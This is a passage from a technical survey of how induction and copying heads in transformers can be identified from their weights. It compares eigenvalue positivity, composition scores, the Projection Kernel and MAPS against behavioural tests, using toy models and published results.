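Size matters because the softmax turns differences between scores into attention. A toy model with four tokens, A, B, C and D, shows how much. Give the residual stream eight dimensions: four hold a one-hot code for the current token and four hold a one-hot code for the previous token. The embedding fills the first four. A previous-token head copies the preceding token's code into the other four, and an induction head compares its own current-token code with the previous-token code at each position. In blocks of four, the matrices are

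$$W_E=\begin{pmatrix}I\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\I&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{QK}=\beta\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the four-by-four identity matrix and $\beta$ is the strength of the match. Multiplying them gives $W=\beta I$. Each token scores $\beta$ against itself and 0 against every other token.

Now run the model on C A B D C A and look at the scores from the final A:

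| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | D | C | A |
| Preceding token | none | C | A | B | D | C |
| Score | 0 | 0 | $\beta$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only B has A before it, so B receives attention $e^\beta/(e^\beta+5)$. With 100 visible positions and still only one match, the attention is $e^\beta/(e^\beta+99)$.

| $\beta$ | Eigenvalue positivity | Trace of $W$ | Attention to B, 6 positions | Attention to B, 100 positions |
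|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

All three heads have ideal matching weights as measured by eigenvalue positivity, but their attention ranges from strong to barely noticeable. The trace rises with $\beta$, but it doesn't depend on how many positions compete for attention. The head would need a $\beta$ of about 8 to keep 0.97 of its attention on B with 100 positions.

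The toy model also shows how much a longer behavioural test lowers the score. With $\beta=5$ and a sequence of 50 distinct tokens repeated once, the toy head gives the target between 0.60 and 0.75 of its attention during the second copy. With 1,000 distinct tokens, the range drops to between 0.07 and 0.13. The head would therefore pass a fixed threshold of 0.3 in the first test and fail it in the second, although its weights are the same.

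The other terms of the path expansion can also change attention even when $W$ stays the same. Suppose the direct comparison of embeddings gives the first token in the toy sequence a score of 4, making it a resting place for the head. Attention to B at $\beta=5$ then drops from 0.97 to 0.72. A longer match can instead raise attention to B. In C A B D C A, the tokens C A come before B and also end the sequence, so a head that matches on two tokens can add another 2 to B's score. With $\beta=2$, this raises attention to B from 0.60 to 0.92. Someone who had examined only $W$ would overestimate the head's attention to B in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

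No real head has $W=\beta I$ over a full vocabulary, because a matrix that passes through 64 dimensions cannot be the identity on 50,000 tokens. But a head can come close enough to be useful. If tokens get random directions in 64 dimensions, the score for a mismatch is around an eighth the size of the score for a match, and can be positive or negative. In the example with 100 positions and $\beta=5$, this only reduces attention to the target from 0.60 to about 0.55.

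Experiments with trained models support the toy model's general form. In Muşat and colleagues' transformer, a single block dominates the second layer's QK weights. This block compares the current token with the token that the first head retrieved, and its large entries lie along the diagonal. Muşat and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a simplified version, which keeps the outputs of different layers in separate dimensions and starts from zero weights. If the data look the same after any rotation of the item and label vectors, training keeps this block exactly equal to a scalar times the identity matrix, and this scalar is the toy model's $\beta$.

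The proof relies heavily on this symmetry, which language lacks. Some words are far more common than others and some are near-synonyms, so a real head may benefit from matching certain tokens more strongly or treating similar tokens alike. The result explains why a multiple of the identity is a natural baseline, but it doesn't give us reason to expect one in GPT-2.

Muşat and colleagues also find that the matching block forms before the first head has learned to attend sharply to the previous token. An untrained first head averages over all the tokens it can see. Each item first appears in that average at its label's position, where fewer other tokens dilute it than at later positions. This gives the second layer a weak signal to learn from. During this stage, $W$ can have a strongly positive diagonal even though the keys still mix many tokens. Weighting by actual previous-token attention,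 as Olsson and colleagues do, makes the trace less likely to indicate a working circuit too early.

For their proofs about timing, Muşat and colleagues count an induction head as present once the strengths of the previous-token step, the match and the output each exceed ½. Their inputs have unit length, so a match of strength ½ multiplies a position's share of attention by at most $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, relative to a mismatch. This threshold is convenient for studying training, but on its own it would admit a head whose attention is nearly uniform.

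### Measuring composition without measuring matching

Before anyone computes eigenvalues, they need to know which heads work together. Elhage and colleagues used the composition score for this. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK}W^{(1)}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK}\rVert_F\;\lVert W^{(1)}_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product in the numerator is large when the earlier head writes into directions that the later head's keys read from. Dividing by the separate norms removes the overall size of the weights, so the score always lies between 0 and 1.

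Two unrelated heads still overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. They report that most pairs of heads in their model compose much less than random matrices would. In a residual stream of 768 dimensions, the chance level is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Even two heads that share all 64 of their dimensions, with equal strength in each, score only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. To get close to 1, both matrices must put nearly all their strength into one shared direction.

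A high composition score shows that one head can influence another's keys, but not that the later head matches equal tokens. The norm discards the signs and positions of the entries. In the toy model with $\beta=2$, one can replace the identity in the induction head's weights with its negative, or with a shifted version that makes A look for B, B for C, C for D and D for A:

| Matching matrix $W$ | Composition score | Trace | Eigenvalue positivity | Attention from the final A to B |
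|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2I$ | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.60 |
| $-2I$ | 0.5 | −8 | −1 | 0.03 |
| 2 × shift by one letter | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The negative version avoids the position that an induction head should attend to. The shifted version puts 0.60 of its attention on D, because D comes after B. All three heads read the same information from the previous-token head with the same strength, so their composition scores are identical (before subtracting the random baseline). The score also leaves out the embedding matrix, so composition in a real model may involve something other than token identity, such as grammar.

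The bug in the 2021 composition diagram came from moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other, a shortcut that is valid for traces and eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. The software should have computed the norm of $W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V$, with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from the later head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ from the earlier one. It instead computed the norm of a rearranged product such as $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^\top$.

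Apart from the embedding factor $W_EW_E^\top$, that is the small matrix $M$ from the eigenvalue calculation. It follows a loop from the directions that the induction head's query uses, through the previous-token head, and back into the induction head's keys. The loop is strong only if the query compares the current token with the same kind of information that the earlier head moved. Co-author Chris Olah notes in the published correction to Elhage and colleagues' work that the faulty measure responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other composition. This is why the original diagram looked so clean. The faulty measure was worse at measuring composition but arguably better at detecting matching, although it still ignored the sign.

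### Comparing subspaces instead

The composition score gives most weight to the directions in which the two matrices are strongest. A pair of heads that lines up in one dominant direction can therefore score higher than a pair that overlaps moderately in many. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a measure that depends only on which directions each head can use, regardless of their strength.

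For K-composition, let $U$ be a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span everything the earlier head can write, and let $U'$ be the same for everything the later head's keys can read. The Projection Kernel is

$$\text{PK}=\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where $m$ is the head dimension and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. To find these, one takes the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. A shared direction contributes 1 and a perpendicular pair contributes 0. If the subspaces share exactly ten axes and are otherwise perpendicular, the value is 10.

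In GPT-2 small, with 64 dimensions per head and 768 in the residual stream, the value can range from 0 to 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate distribution for random subspaces, with a mean of $64^2/768\approx5.3$ and a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so even a modest overlap looks very unlikely to be chance. They caution against treating this as a strict significance test, because values from real weights vary more than the formula predicts, even for the pairings closest to random.

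The Projection Kernel and the composition score have been compared in a public two-layer attention-only model. All the heads were scored by their attention to identify the two strongest previous-token heads (first layer) and the two strongest induction heads (second layer). The Projection Kernel is large for exactly two pairs, which link each previous-token head to the top induction head. The composition score is high for only one of these pairs and noisier across the rest. Choosing the top two always selects two heads, so the second induction head may be weak, and neither result reveals much about it.

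In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues compute both measures for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. For output-to-key pairs, which correspond to K-composition, the rank correlation between the measures is 0.844, but it falls to −0.110 among pairs in the top 3% by either measure. Someone searching for circuits will look only at the top pairs, so the choice of measure largely determines which pairs they find.

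Some drop is expected because a pair enters the restricted group by ranking high on one measure, even if it ranks low on the other. This kind of selection weakens any correlation. For two normally distributed measures with the same overall correlation, it would reduce the correlation to roughly zero. The −0.110 therefore doesn't show that the measures relate differently among the top pairs. It does show that the two lists of leading candidates differ a great deal, and Yamagiwa and colleagues note that many pairs that lead only by composition score have a small Projection Kernel.

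Some evidence suggests that the Projection Kernel gives a better list of head pairs than the composition score. Yamagiwa and colleagues rank head pairs by each measure and check how well the ranking recovers a set of labelled heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In GPT-2 small, the set contains heads that earlier researchers found important for working out which person in a sentence receives something, plus extra previous-token and induction heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled by attention. For output-to-key pairs, the Projection Kernel gets 0.451 and the composition score 0.352. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the figures are 0.369 and 0.275, but a simpler composition score that uses only the output and key weights gets 0.379. So some of the Projection Kernel's advantage may come from leaving out the other two weight matrices rather than from ignoring strength. The labelled heads also do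 many different jobs, so this is only an indirect test of finding induction circuits.

The composition score can also be hard to reproduce. Researchers often simplify a model's weights before analysing them, in ways that leave its output unchanged, and Yamagiwa and colleagues find that this can alter the score substantially. The matrix $W$ is safer because it starts and ends at tokens. Changing the coordinates of the residual stream in between does not affect it, provided all the weights change consistently.

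For detecting a matching step, the Projection Kernel is even less specific than the composition score. It uses only the earlier head's output weights and the later head's key weights, so it can't show what the later head's query matches. It would give the same value to all three toy heads in the table above. A large overlap also doesn't show that the earlier head attends to the previous token. In GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 4 (counting both from 0) has large output-to-key values with many later heads, yet it attends mostly to its own position, so it does not supply their keys with the identity of the preceding token. A sensible order is to use one of these measures to find likely partners, check that the earlier head attends to the previous token, and then compute the eigenvalues of $W$ for the pair.

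### Where the weights and the behaviour agree

In Elhage and colleagues' plot of QK against OV eigenvalue positivity, the induction heads all fall in the extreme corner where both are high. The software bug makes the earlier worry about circularity somewhat more serious. The faulty measure that first drew attention to these heads responded to the loop from query to key, which is part of what the eigenvalues were then used to test. But $M$ and $-M$ have the same norm, so selecting the heads this way still does not explain why their eigenvalues came out positive.

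In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a similar structure in other two-layer attention-only models. The previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual token embedding, much as in the toy model. K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit. Scherlis also tested how much of the head's usefulness exact matching explains. He replaced its attention scores with a rule under which the head attends to the first token and to any position whose preceding token equals the current one. This recovered about 65% of the loss the model incurs without the head. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The diagonal of $W$ thus accounts for most of what the head does in these models but leaves a sizeable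 part unexplained.

Olsson and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two tests. In an appendix, they plot each head's previous-token trace against its prefix-matching score for their small attention-only models, and report that the two correlate well. The trace uses the candidate head's weights and the attention of earlier heads on a different text, but not the candidate's own attention, so the two measurements could have disagreed.

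Individual heads can be exceptions even when the two scores correlate well across heads. Most heads are not induction heads and should score low on both tests, so a few strong ones can produce much of the correlation. The relationship should also be nonlinear, since in the toy model traces of 4, 8 and 20 correspond to attention of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.97. The comparison supports using either test to find the strong induction heads in these models, but it is less informative about heads with intermediate scores.

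The models in this comparison also suit the trace unusually well because they have no MLP layers and add no positional information to the residual stream, which rules out the alternative mechanism seen in GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues also tracked the trace during training in their larger models, for a sample of 100 heads in each, but their published check of the trace against the prefix-matching score covers only the small attention-only models.

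## Finding the copying step in the weights

Once an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier match, its OV circuit has to raise that token's logit. In the simplest case this step involves only one head, which makes it easier to read from the weights than the matching step. Multiplying the head's OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives

$$C=W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E ,$$

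a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. The column for token $b$ lists what the head adds to each logit when all its attention is on $b$. (Some researchers use the transpose, with the attended tokens as rows.) Copying appears on the diagonal, where each entry is a token's effect on its own logit.

The effect shrinks in proportion when the head gives a token less than full attention. In the Dursley example, the head puts 0.96 of its attention on "urs". If the diagonal entry for "urs" is 4, the head adds 3.84 to that logit. This multiplies the odds of "urs" by about 47 relative to a token whose logit doesn't change.

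$C$ doesn't depend on the current token, so a head can't adjust what it writes to suit that token. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in their one-layer models. A head that attends to "keep" and helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". An induction head avoids this problem because its correct output depends only on the attended token.

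Like the behavioural copying score, the table covers only the head's direct effect on the logits.

### Three summary statistics

$C$ is far too large to inspect entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues discuss three ways to summarise how much a head copies:

- Eigenvalue positivity, $\sum\lambda_i/\sum|\lambda_i|$, computed as for the matching matrix.
- The diagonal, which shows how many tokens raise their own logit and by how much.
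- The share of tokens that are their own top output, meaning that the largest entry in a token's column is its own.

A looser version of the last statistic counts a token if it is among its own top $k$ outputs. This allows for variants of the same word, with a capital letter or a leading space, which are separate tokens and may rank above the original.

A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mix of tokens raises the logits of that same mix. The mix might be broad, such as all plural words, or narrow, such as the different spellings of one word.

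The trace connects the first two statistics:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i=\operatorname{tr}C=\sum_b C_{bb}.$$

The numerator of eigenvalue positivity is therefore the sum of the diagonal, so a head whose eigenvalue positivity is above zero raises a token's own logit on average over the vocabulary. The third statistic has no exact link to the others, because it depends on how each diagonal entry compares with the rest of its column.

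The reordering that makes the matching matrix's eigenvalues quick to compute works here too. It replaces $C$ with the small matrix $W_VW_EW_UW_O$, in which the product $W_EW_U$ is the same for every head in the model. *ReDeEP* (2024) uses copying heads to detect when a model's answer departs from the documents it was given. It treats the eigenvalues as taking too much computation for large models and estimates the share of positive ones from the trace. The reordering makes this estimate unnecessary. The estimate can also be wrong, since a matrix with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 has a positive trace although three of the four are negative.

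In the same example, only 25% of the eigenvalues are positive, but the positivity is 7/13, or about 0.54, because it weights each eigenvalue by its size. Descriptions of positivity often fail to distinguish it from a count of positive eigenvalues. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the number of positive real eigenvalues. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the correct formula but calls the result a fraction, even though it reports a negative value, −0.65, for one QK circuit.

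Eigenvalues can also be complex, and then the matrix partly rotates one mix of tokens into another. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum but still count towards the absolute values. One QK circuit in the 2025 paper has a pair at about $2.3\pm1.6i$, which adds 4.6 to the numerator and 5.6 to the denominator. Rotation therefore moves positivity towards zero. Elhage and colleagues found many complex eigenvalues in randomly initialised OV circuits, and a rough balance between positive and negative ones, so a head with almost entirely positive eigenvalues is unlikely to arise by chance.

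### Where the statistics disagree

Four matrices for a two-token vocabulary show how the statistics can disagree. As before, columns stand for attended tokens and rows for the logits they change. The last column of the table gives the positivity after subtracting the mean of each column of $C$, which corresponds to subtracting row means from the matching matrix.

| $C$ | Eigenvalues | Positivity | Mean of diagonal | Tokens that are their own top output | Positivity after subtracting column means |
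|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | both | 1 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | neither (ties) | undefined |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4, −2 | 0.33 | 1 | both | 1 |
| $\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 2 | 1 | 1.5 | second only | 1 |

The first head is an ideal copier. The second has perfect positivity but no effect on the probabilities. The third copies both tokens, but its positivity is low because it also lowers the average logit. Subtracting the column means corrects the positivity scores of the second and third heads.

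It doesn't help with the fourth. Attending to the first token lowers the first token's logit by 1 and raises the second's by 3. Attending to the second token lowers the first token's logit by 2 and raises the second's by 4. Both eigenvalues are positive, even though the head promotes the second token whichever token it attends to.

This is possible because the eigenvectors, $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-3)$, point in nearly the same direction. The first token by itself is the difference between two larger vectors:

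$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}2\\-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix leaves the first vector unchanged and doubles the second. Because the second is subtracted, doubling it turns the first token's own entry from $3-2=1$ into $3-4=-1$. A symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues can't do this, because its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles, so its diagonal entries must all be positive. But nothing in training makes $C$ symmetric.

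Elhage and colleagues say that positive eigenvalues mean a matrix is "copying on average". They still regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, because in their models this measure agrees with the other two statistics and with inspection of individual entries. It makes sense to screen all the heads for positive eigenvalues, then check the diagonal and the top outputs for the heads that matter.

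Some disagreements reflect real differences in what a head copies. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such a head raises thousands of related tokens about equally, so it can have high positivity even if almost no token is its own top output. The one-layer head that attends to " Ralph" and raises "alph" copies part of a word, but the effect is off the diagonal because the two strings are different tokens.

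### Most copying heads are not induction heads

In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive OV eigenvalues. A one-layer model can't contain induction heads of the standard kind, so a search that relied on OV copying alone would produce 10 false positives.

These copying heads attend to different positions than induction heads do, but both can have the same $C$. Olsson and colleagues therefore describe induction heads as a subset of copying heads. Positive OV eigenvalues can help identify an induction head only when the QK circuit also shows a matching step.

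### Raw embeddings or embeddings after the first MLP

In an attention-only model, $W_E$ is the natural input to the table. In a model with MLPs, the first MLP adds a nonlinear function of the embedding to the residual stream before the second layer's heads read it. A head may have learned to read this processed version of the token, so a table built from raw embeddings could miss its copying.

The usual remedy is to replace each token's embedding $e_b$ with an effective embedding,

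$$\tilde e_b=e_b+\text{MLP}_0\bigl(\text{LN}(e_b)\bigr),$$

where LN is the layer normalisation before the first MLP. The MLP is nonlinear, but it processes each position separately, so one can run it once for every vocabulary entry and store the results as the columns of a new matrix $\widetilde W_E$. The product $W_UW_{OV}\widetilde W_E$ is again a token-to-logit table, and all three statistics apply to it.

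*Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) uses this form to examine three heads, one of which tends to copy its input, and reports that it "gives better results" than the raw embedding. *Copy Suppression* (2023) also includes the first MLP in its table for a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. The notation $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$ doesn't show whether the original embedding is added back, so anyone repeating the calculation would need to determine this.

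The effective embedding is still only an approximation of what later heads read. In a standard transformer, the first attention layer adds information from other positions before the first MLP runs, and a head in layer 20 reads a residual stream that many more layers have changed. For heads in the first layer, the raw embedding is the right input because they run before the MLP.

Choosing whichever input gives "better results" can also bias the count of copying heads. If researchers pick the version in which more heads appear to copy, the count partly reflects that choice. It is better to check which version more accurately predicts what the heads write when the model runs.

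### Reading copying across whole models with MAPS

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) applies the OV table to every head in six language models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama-3.1. Its method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), scores each head on 20 relations between tokens, including copying (a word and itself), a country and its capital, a verb and its past tense, and a word and its translation.

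For a relation $R$ with a list $D_R$ of source–target pairs $(s,t)$, the score is

$$\phi_R=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf 1\bigl[t\text{ is among the top }k\text{ outputs for }s\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For copying, Elhelo and Geva sampled 500 common words and kept the 432 to 450 that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. They set $k=1$ for GPT-2, Phi-2 and Pythia, so the score is the share of these words that are their own top output. For Llama-3.1 they set $k=3$, because its vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of each word.

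Ranking within a column has an advantage over the trace and the eigenvalues because the length of a token's embedding doesn't affect it. Doubling that length doubles every entry in the token's column, and so its contribution to the trace, but leaves the order of its outputs the same. The score therefore gives every word on the list equal weight. But it doesn't measure the size of the head's output, so a head with a negligible effect on the model can get a perfect score.

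Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. For copying in Llama-3.1, that means at least 68 of 450 words. To check the threshold, they applied the method to random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones in each layer. For five models, none of the random matrices passed for any relation. For GPT-2 xl, five passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. The threshold produces few false positives, but this check doesn't measure how many copying heads the threshold misses.

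The MAPS test may miss many copying heads. Only two heads in Llama-3.1 8B pass it for copying, and the higher of them scores just 0.18. About 30 heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. If most of those are induction heads, they must raise the logits of the tokens they attend to, yet at most two of their counterparts in Llama-3.1 pass the test. Part of the reason may be that variants of the same word take the top three places. Elhelo and Geva list 13 tokens for "water" in Llama-3.1, including capitalised forms and translations, but only five in Pythia. A head that raised all 13 could help with copying without ranking the exact token in the top three. Changes to the residual stream after the first MLP could also keep copying from showing up in the table.

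By eigenvalue positivity, 10 of 12 heads in a small one-layer model copy, while only two of 1,024 in Llama-3.1 8B do by the MAPS threshold. The models differ too, so the gap isn't purely due to method, but a count of copying heads is hard to interpret without knowing the statistic and cut-off used.

### Testing MAPS against running models

To test whether the scores from the weights predict behaviour, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by a source word. They multiplied each head's output at that word's position by the unembedding and gave the head a second score based on whether the target was among the top $k$ tokens. They then measured the correlation between the two scores across heads, first with each head's attention forced onto the source word (without context) and then with its normal attention (with context).

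In a separate experiment, the models completed a copying task with prompts in the pattern "cat-> cat; water-> water;" followed by a new word and an arrow. The heads with the highest copying scores were then removed by setting their outputs to zero at the final position. The table shows the copying results for the five models.

| Model | Heads at or above 15% | Highest score | Correlation without context | Correlation with context | Heads removed | Accuracy before and after |
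|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 35 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 150 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 150 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
| Pythia 12B | 9 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 150 | 1.00 → 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 150 | 1.00 → 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 250 | 0.97 → 0.68 |

The correlations without context are high, which supports using the OV table to predict what a head writes when it attends to a given token. They stay fairly high for words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In Pythia 12B, the correlation drops from 0.91 in a matched comparison to 0.85. With normal attention, the correlation barely changes in the Llama models but falls sharply in the other three. The OV table doesn't determine where a head attends, so a head that can copy a word may be attending to something else.

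This matters especially for induction heads. The prompt "This is a document about England" contains no earlier "England", so an induction head would have nothing to match. The test with normal attention therefore doesn't measure whether the head would copy after a match, and neither does Olsson and colleagues' copying score.

The removal experiment gives causal evidence that the scores identify heads that copying depends on. Removing the copying heads from Pythia 12B lowers copying accuracy from 1.00 to 0.68, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads leaves it at 1.00. In the other models, random removal lowers accuracy by at most 0.01. The damage in Pythia 12B is fairly specific to copying, since average accuracy on three other tasks falls only from 0.95 to 0.88. It is less specific in Llama-3.1 70B, where accuracy on the other tasks falls from 0.97 to 0.75, almost as much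 as on copying.

The experiment is better evidence for the ranking of heads than for the 15% threshold. Elhelo and Geva removed 150 heads from each model, but only nine of those in Pythia 12B and two of those in Llama-3.1 8B pass the threshold. The large drops in accuracy may therefore come mostly from heads that MAPS would not label as copying heads.

The task also doesn't isolate induction. Suppose the prompt ends with "water-> water; stone->". The correct answer is "stone", but an induction head that matches only the arrow will find the earlier arrow and promote "water". To help with this task, a head has to attend to the word before the arrow, which is a different attention pattern. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model needs some of these heads to copy, but not that any of them are induction heads.

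Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that MAPS leaves out the QK circuit and the bias terms, which are constants that some models add to a head's values and outputs. They account for the first MLP by using effective embeddings for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where raw embeddings gave better results. They don't model the changes that later MLPs make. MAPS also finds fewer interpretable heads in early layers, perhaps because those heads write information for later layers in a form that doesn't correspond to output tokens.

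### Checking the behavioural copying score

Olsson and colleagues used OV eigenvalue positivity to validate their behavioural copying score. In an appendix, they plotted the two measures against each other for the heads in their small attention-only models and reported that the measures correlate well, but gave no coefficient.

The agreement is informative because the two measures could easily have differed. Eigenvalue positivity covers the whole vocabulary and ignores attention, whereas the behavioural score depends on where the head attends in a small sample of random tokens. The behavioural score also sets negative effects on the logits to zero, while the eigenvalues reflect both signs. Copying is common in small models, so the correlation probably doesn't depend on a few exceptional heads, as the correlation for prefix matching might.

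The published check doesn't cover models with MLPs, where positivity calculated from raw embeddings may be less accurate. For larger models, the closest evidence is Elhelo and Geva's comparison, which uses a different weight-based score and a different behavioural test. Its copying correlations with normal attention range from 0.45 to 0.81, which suggests that the OV table is still a useful guide to what heads write in these models, but that its reliability varies considerably between models.

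## Induction heads that the standard weight test misses

Some heads score high on repeated random tokens but low on the previous-token trace. The trace measures only one way of building an induction head, in which the query comes from the current token's plain embedding and the key comes from a previous-token head's output. Olsson and colleagues chose it as the simplest term that could produce prefix matching. A head that attends to the same position through a different mechanism will score high on the behavioural test but low on the trace.

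### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the residual stream at position 2 holds both the token and the fact that it is at position 2. In the sequence "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "was", "Mr", "D", the mechanism would work like this:

1. At position 7, an earlier head attends to the previous "D", at position 2. Researchers call this a duplicate-token head.
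2. Its OV circuit copies the position vector for 2 into the residual stream at position 7.
3. The induction head's query reads that vector and converts it into the vector for position 3.
4. The keys carry each position's own vector, so position 3 matches and the head attends to "urs".

No step records which token came before "urs". The earlier head feeds the query (Q-composition), and the keys need only position vectors, so the previous-token trace can be zero.

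A rotation is enough to turn 2 into 3. Suppose that two dimensions of the residual stream encode position $i$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i)$. Rotating the point by $\omega$ gives the code for $i+1$, and $W_{QK}$ can do this because a rotation is a linear map. If the earlier copy is at position $s$, the score for position $j$ is proportional to $\cos(\omega(s+1-j))$, which is highest at $j=s+1$. With $\omega=45°$, a strength of 10 and $s=2$, the numbers are:

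| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 | −7.1 | −10 |
| Attention | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A single circle repeats every eight positions, so a real model would need several with different speeds.

This mechanism should have trouble when a token has more than one earlier copy. If "D" had occurred at positions 2 and 4 and the duplicate-token head split its attention evenly, the query would contain the average of the two position vectors. With only this one circle, position 4 would get the highest attention score, although the correct targets are 3 and 5. More circles or a duplicate-token head that picks one copy would reduce the error. Still, a head whose score drops sharply as the number of copies increases is worth checking for pointer arithmetic.

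The mechanism needs position information in the residual stream because an OV circuit can copy only what is there. Olsson and colleagues' models add position information only when computing attention, so the duplicate-token head would have no position vector to copy. A model without position vectors could in principle compute positions itself. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction in which one attention-plus-MLP block recovers every token's absolute position using the start token. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not produce them.

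To extend the weight test, one can build a table of positions instead of tokens. With $e_s$ for the position vector at $s$, and $W^{\text{dup}}_{OV}$ for the duplicate-token head's OV matrix, the entries are

$$P_{sj}=e_s^\top\,(W^{\text{dup}}_{OV})^\top\,W_{QK}\,e_j .$$

In a pointer head, the largest entry in each row should be at $j=s+1$. GPT-2 has 1,024 positions, so the table is small enough to inspect. Averaging attention from position $t$ to $t-N$ on repeated random tokens is an easy way to find candidates for the duplicate-token head, whereas induction heads attend to $t-N+1$. As with token embeddings, the first MLP may alter the position vectors before they reach later heads.

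The 2022 remark gives no head numbers or measurements, and there is little direct evidence beyond it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence. Two of the heads, called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second mention of a name to the first, and the paper hypothesises that they copy the first mention's position. But in this circuit the position signal goes to later heads other than the induction heads, and the paper links the induction heads to previous-token heads through K-composition. It also says that some of the checks needed to validate the roles of the duplicate-token and induction heads were not done for lack of time. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one of these K-composition links, from head 11 in layer 4 to head 5 in layer 5, so the latter, the best-known induction head in GPT-2 small, seems to use the ordinary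 mechanism.

GPT-2 does have the parts for pointer arithmetic. A LessWrong post, *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, identifies three duplicate-token heads in the first layer, one of which favours nearby copies. It suggests that neurons built on such heads could help with induction but doesn't show that they do. The illustrated tutorial *Induction heads* says the Q-composition version seems to form less easily because it has to move position information and operate on it. Pointer arithmetic is a plausible reason for a GPT-2 head to fail the trace, but no published demonstration for a specific head has been found.

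### Matching on more than one token

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a construction in which a head can match on $k$ tokens. The first layer has $k$ heads, and head $h$ attends exactly $h$ positions back, regardless of content, and copies the token there. Every position then holds its own token and a record of the $k$ tokens before it, and the second layer compares these records token by token.

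Each comparison has its own matching matrix. To compare the token $a$ places before the current one with the token $a+1$ places before the attended position, the head uses

$$W_{(a)}=W_E^\top\,(W^{[a]}_{OV})^\top\,W_{QK}\,W^{[a+1]}_{OV}\,W_E ,$$

where $W^{[a]}_{OV}$ belongs to an earlier head that looks $a$ places back and $W^{[0]}_{OV}$ is the identity. The standard test computes only $W_{(0)}$. The extension is to compute $W_{(1)}$ and $W_{(2)}$ too and take the trace of each.

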